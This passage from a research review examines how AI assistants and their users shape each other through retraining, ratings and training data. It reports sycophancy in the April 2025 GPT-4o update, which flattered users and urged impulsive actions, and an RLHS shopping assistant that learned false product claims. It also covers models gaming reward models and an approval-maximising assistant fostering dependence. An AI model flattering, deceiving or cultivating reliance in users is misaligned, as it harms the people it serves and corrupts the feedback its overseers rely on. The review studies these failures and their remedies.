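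The team then simulated the loop in text. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that summarised everybody's opinions. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. The average opinion on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg damaged her legacy by not retiring from the US Supreme Court rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. The simulation didn't retrain any model or give the simulated people new evidence about the topic, so it mainly shows how one language model behaves when it keeps summarising and reconsidering its own opinions.

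Qiu and colleagues took their real data from WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's GPT models on a free site. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree and measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the hypothesis holds, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when the site switches to a newer version of a model.

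Over time, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version switches on the main measure, but not on every alternative measure. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for time and other factors. In this analysis, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after version switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline on the main measure was narrowly non-significant (p = 0.07).

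A drop in the range of subjects users write about when a new version replaces an old one suggests that the new version affected their choice of subjects. It doesn't show that the feedback loop was responsible, because the new version also differs in ability, tone and the tasks it suits. People may also write about fewer subjects without holding a narrower range of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. To isolate the loop's effect, a developer could train two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent users, then randomly assign people to them for several rounds of retraining.

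*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives further reason for caution. It followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months. Individuals barely changed their habits, while the user population changed about three times as much because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A fall in variety across WildChat could likewise come from a change in who was using the site. The analysis of individual users guards against this, but it also gives the weakest evidence for lock-in. Hicke and Tomlinson add that WildChat contains an unusually large share of heavy, skilled users. Their study measured tasks, subjects and the complexity of messages but not values, so it isn't a replication.

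*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that 7,955 chatbot users quickly settled into their own ways of writing to the assistant and explored less than an open text box would allow. Habits that form this early could be hard to undo, but they may have nothing to do with retraining.

### When answers become training data

Assistants can also influence their successors through the text they produce, if people post it online and developers collect it as training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this amplifies a bias. For example, a dataset might contain photographs of health workers, two thirds of them labelled "nurse", with nothing in the images to distinguish nurses from doctors. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every new photograph "nurse". If it labels half of each round's new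 data, the share labelled "nurse" climbs from 67% towards 83%. A model that samples its answers, choosing "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, leaves the share at 67%.

Suppose each round adds m examples from people and k from the model, and training never shifts the bias by more than δ from that of the training data. Then the total amplification can never exceed

δ × (m + k)/m

With a δ of 2 percentage points, the limit is 4 points if half the new data comes from people, and 20 points if a tenth does. There is no limit if none does. In tests on language generation, toxicity and repetition grew over the rounds, much more under beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words, than under sampling.

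In the two-topic model's terms, sampling keeps the multiplier k near 1, while always giving the top answer makes it very large. But sampling still preserves any bias already in the data. The bound also assumes that new human examples come from the original distribution, so it doesn't cover changes in users. If an assistant has changed how people write or think, their new text will reflect that change. Text from before the shift, or from people who don't use the assistant, would be a better anchor.

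In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) allowed users to change as well. In their model, a system generates candidates, users pick those that suit them, the picks become training data, and users' preferences move towards the system's average output. If the system trains only on those picks, any output with a large enough head start becomes the only one it produces, and preferences follow. If the developer mixes in enough reference data, meaning real examples in fixed proportions, the system reaches the same end state wherever it starts.

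The proof requires reference data to make up about 88% of the data, even if users pick their favourite output at most 1.22 times as often as their least favourite. At the much higher selectivity in the paper's main experiments, users' picks could make up only about a ten-billionth of the data.

In practice, far less reference data was enough. With simulated users who preferred aeroplanes, an image generator trained only on the images they picked went from producing about 10% aeroplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds. With 90% reference data, its output stayed close to an even mix of ten subjects. When the researchers weighted the reference data towards four subjects they wanted to protect, it kept each of them above 8% of the output while making up only a third of the training data. Reference data spread evenly across the subjects failed to do this even when it made up half of the training data.

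However, these runs provide little evidence about how to prevent a shift in users. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output per round, or at most 18% over the whole run, so the generator was mostly narrowing to fit what users already wanted. Developers also determine the end state by choosing the reference mix, so they have to justify it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

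The best-documented failure of user ratings in an assistant involved an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the failure lasted less than a week. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

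The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the assistant's memory of past conversations made the problem worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how a modest bias in ratings can increase sycophancy. If answers that endorse the user's stated belief earn a higher reward on average than other answers, training for reward makes endorsement more common. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent this increase.

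OpenAI did not catch the problem before launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results. Over the weekend after the release, user feedback and internal monitoring made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

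After the GPT‑4o sycophancy episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural faults even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

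OpenAI corrected this faulty reward by rolling back the update. The incident doesn't demonstrate entrenchment, because OpenAI reported no lasting change in users and attributed the fault to the new mix of rewards, not to ratings from people whom earlier versions had changed. But a rollback can't undo changes in users. If the update had persuaded people to expect constant agreement, that expectation would have affected their ratings of the restored model.

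Retraining the reward model on the assistant's latest answers can reinforce the faults it is supposed to catch. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that an assistant can learn to produce poor answers that the reward model overrates, and that training the next reward model on those answers can strengthen the error. Ordinary training does not account for the effect of today's answers on tomorrow's reward model, just as ordinary retraining does not account for users' response. Adding a term for this effect prevented the collapse in small simulations and in a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In this work the reward model changes in response to the assistant while people's real preferences stay fixed, so the method corrects a wrong estimate of what people want but would not undo a change in what they want.

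### Asking for more varied answers

If a shared model makes its users more alike, the obvious remedy is to make its answers vary more. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended questions. In its best-known example, 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time, and the answers seemed to form just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

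Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but so did dozens of rare images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, across the full set. They also questioned the measure of similarity. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas scored above the original paper's threshold for near-identical answers, because they answered the same question. Pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither paper compared the models with people answering the same questions.

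*Artificial Hivemind* found that a sampling method meant to increase variety had little effect, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that changing the prompt, which any developer or user can do immediately, reliably made answers more varied. But they did not measure any effect on the people reading the answers.

In the two-topic model, variety alone wouldn't stop users' average lean from drifting to the extreme. If a shared assistant gave different users different mixes with the same average as before, users would stay further apart, but their average lean would drift just as fast. To stop the drift, the developer would have to change the average mix, which reference data can do.

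### Group approval and personal settings

A developer could reward answers that opposed groups both approve of, instead of answers with a high average rating. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback", but gave no method or results. The studies of the loop by Qiu, Wei and Thejaswi and their colleagues don't test such a reward, so its effect on entrenchment in assistants is uncertain.

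A bridging reward would probably succeed only partly. It should reduce political sycophancy, because an answer that tells a conservative user she is right about immigration would score badly with liberal raters. It would do little about flattering someone's business plan, because people on both sides enjoy flattery. Bridging misses such shared shifts, which are the main risk when everyone uses the same model. The reward would also require people from both groups to rate the same answer, but most answers appear in one person's private conversation.

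User settings are already widely used. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT users could already write standing instructions, and OpenAI promised to let them choose among default personalities. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode includes measurements of whether such settings protect users from a shift.

Theorists disagree on whether personal assistants would help. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, assistants that learn partly from each user's own writing can preserve differences between writers. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation only replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each user. By their formula, lock-in is harder with a single user, because λ₁ × λ₂ has to exceed 1, a threshold that is lower for larger groups. But a personal assistant would probably give its user's views far more weight than a shared one does. Settings also help only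 if people change how they use the assistant, which Hicke and Tomlinson found they rarely do.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

Researchers have tested delayed ratings more directly than group approval or settings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants with simulated customers who had to ask about the products' features because they couldn't see them. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the feature the customer needed. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, and buying nothing scored 0.

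When the simulated customers rated the conversation immediately, training raised their satisfaction while the actual value of their purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution. The researchers then showed the rater a simulated outcome before collecting ratings, such as whether the product turned out to have the feature. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and actual value. The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so false claims don't improve the rating. In a study with human participants, the assistant trained on hindsight ratings also produced better purchases and higher satisfaction than the one trained on immediate ratings.

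Real outcomes take longer to collect. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built BITE, a browser extension that prompts users for a rating after a conversation and again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations and 71 follow-up ratings from eight people. When participants revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it (p = 0.045), often after checking other sources. The study shows that the method is workable, but eight participants are too few to estimate how often people change their minds. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings.

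A delayed rating differs from a reward for long-term approval, which can encourage an assistant to make people dependent on it. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models reliance as the share of decisions in which a person does what the assistant advises. Each message can raise reliance by a fraction of the gap between its current level and 100%. If that fraction is a tenth and reliance never fades, it climbs from zero to 79% in 15 rounds. An assistant that maximises total approval will build reliance once the relationship is long enough for the added approval to outweigh the effort. In Oberman's worked example, the approval-maximising strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

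In the model, resetting the assistant's memory often enough removes that incentive but doesn't restore what the person has already lost. Ratings of particular outcomes avoid part of the problem because the person reports whether the advice worked. But the assistant may have changed that person's preferences, so the ratings can't replace a comparison with people who haven't used the assistant.

Liang and colleagues trained on simulated outcomes, while Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected real ones without training on them. To test whether delayed ratings prevent entrenchment, researchers would need to train on real outcomes over several rounds. They would randomly assign people to two assistants, repeatedly retrain one on its users' later judgements and the other on immediate ratings, and compare how the two groups' beliefs change.
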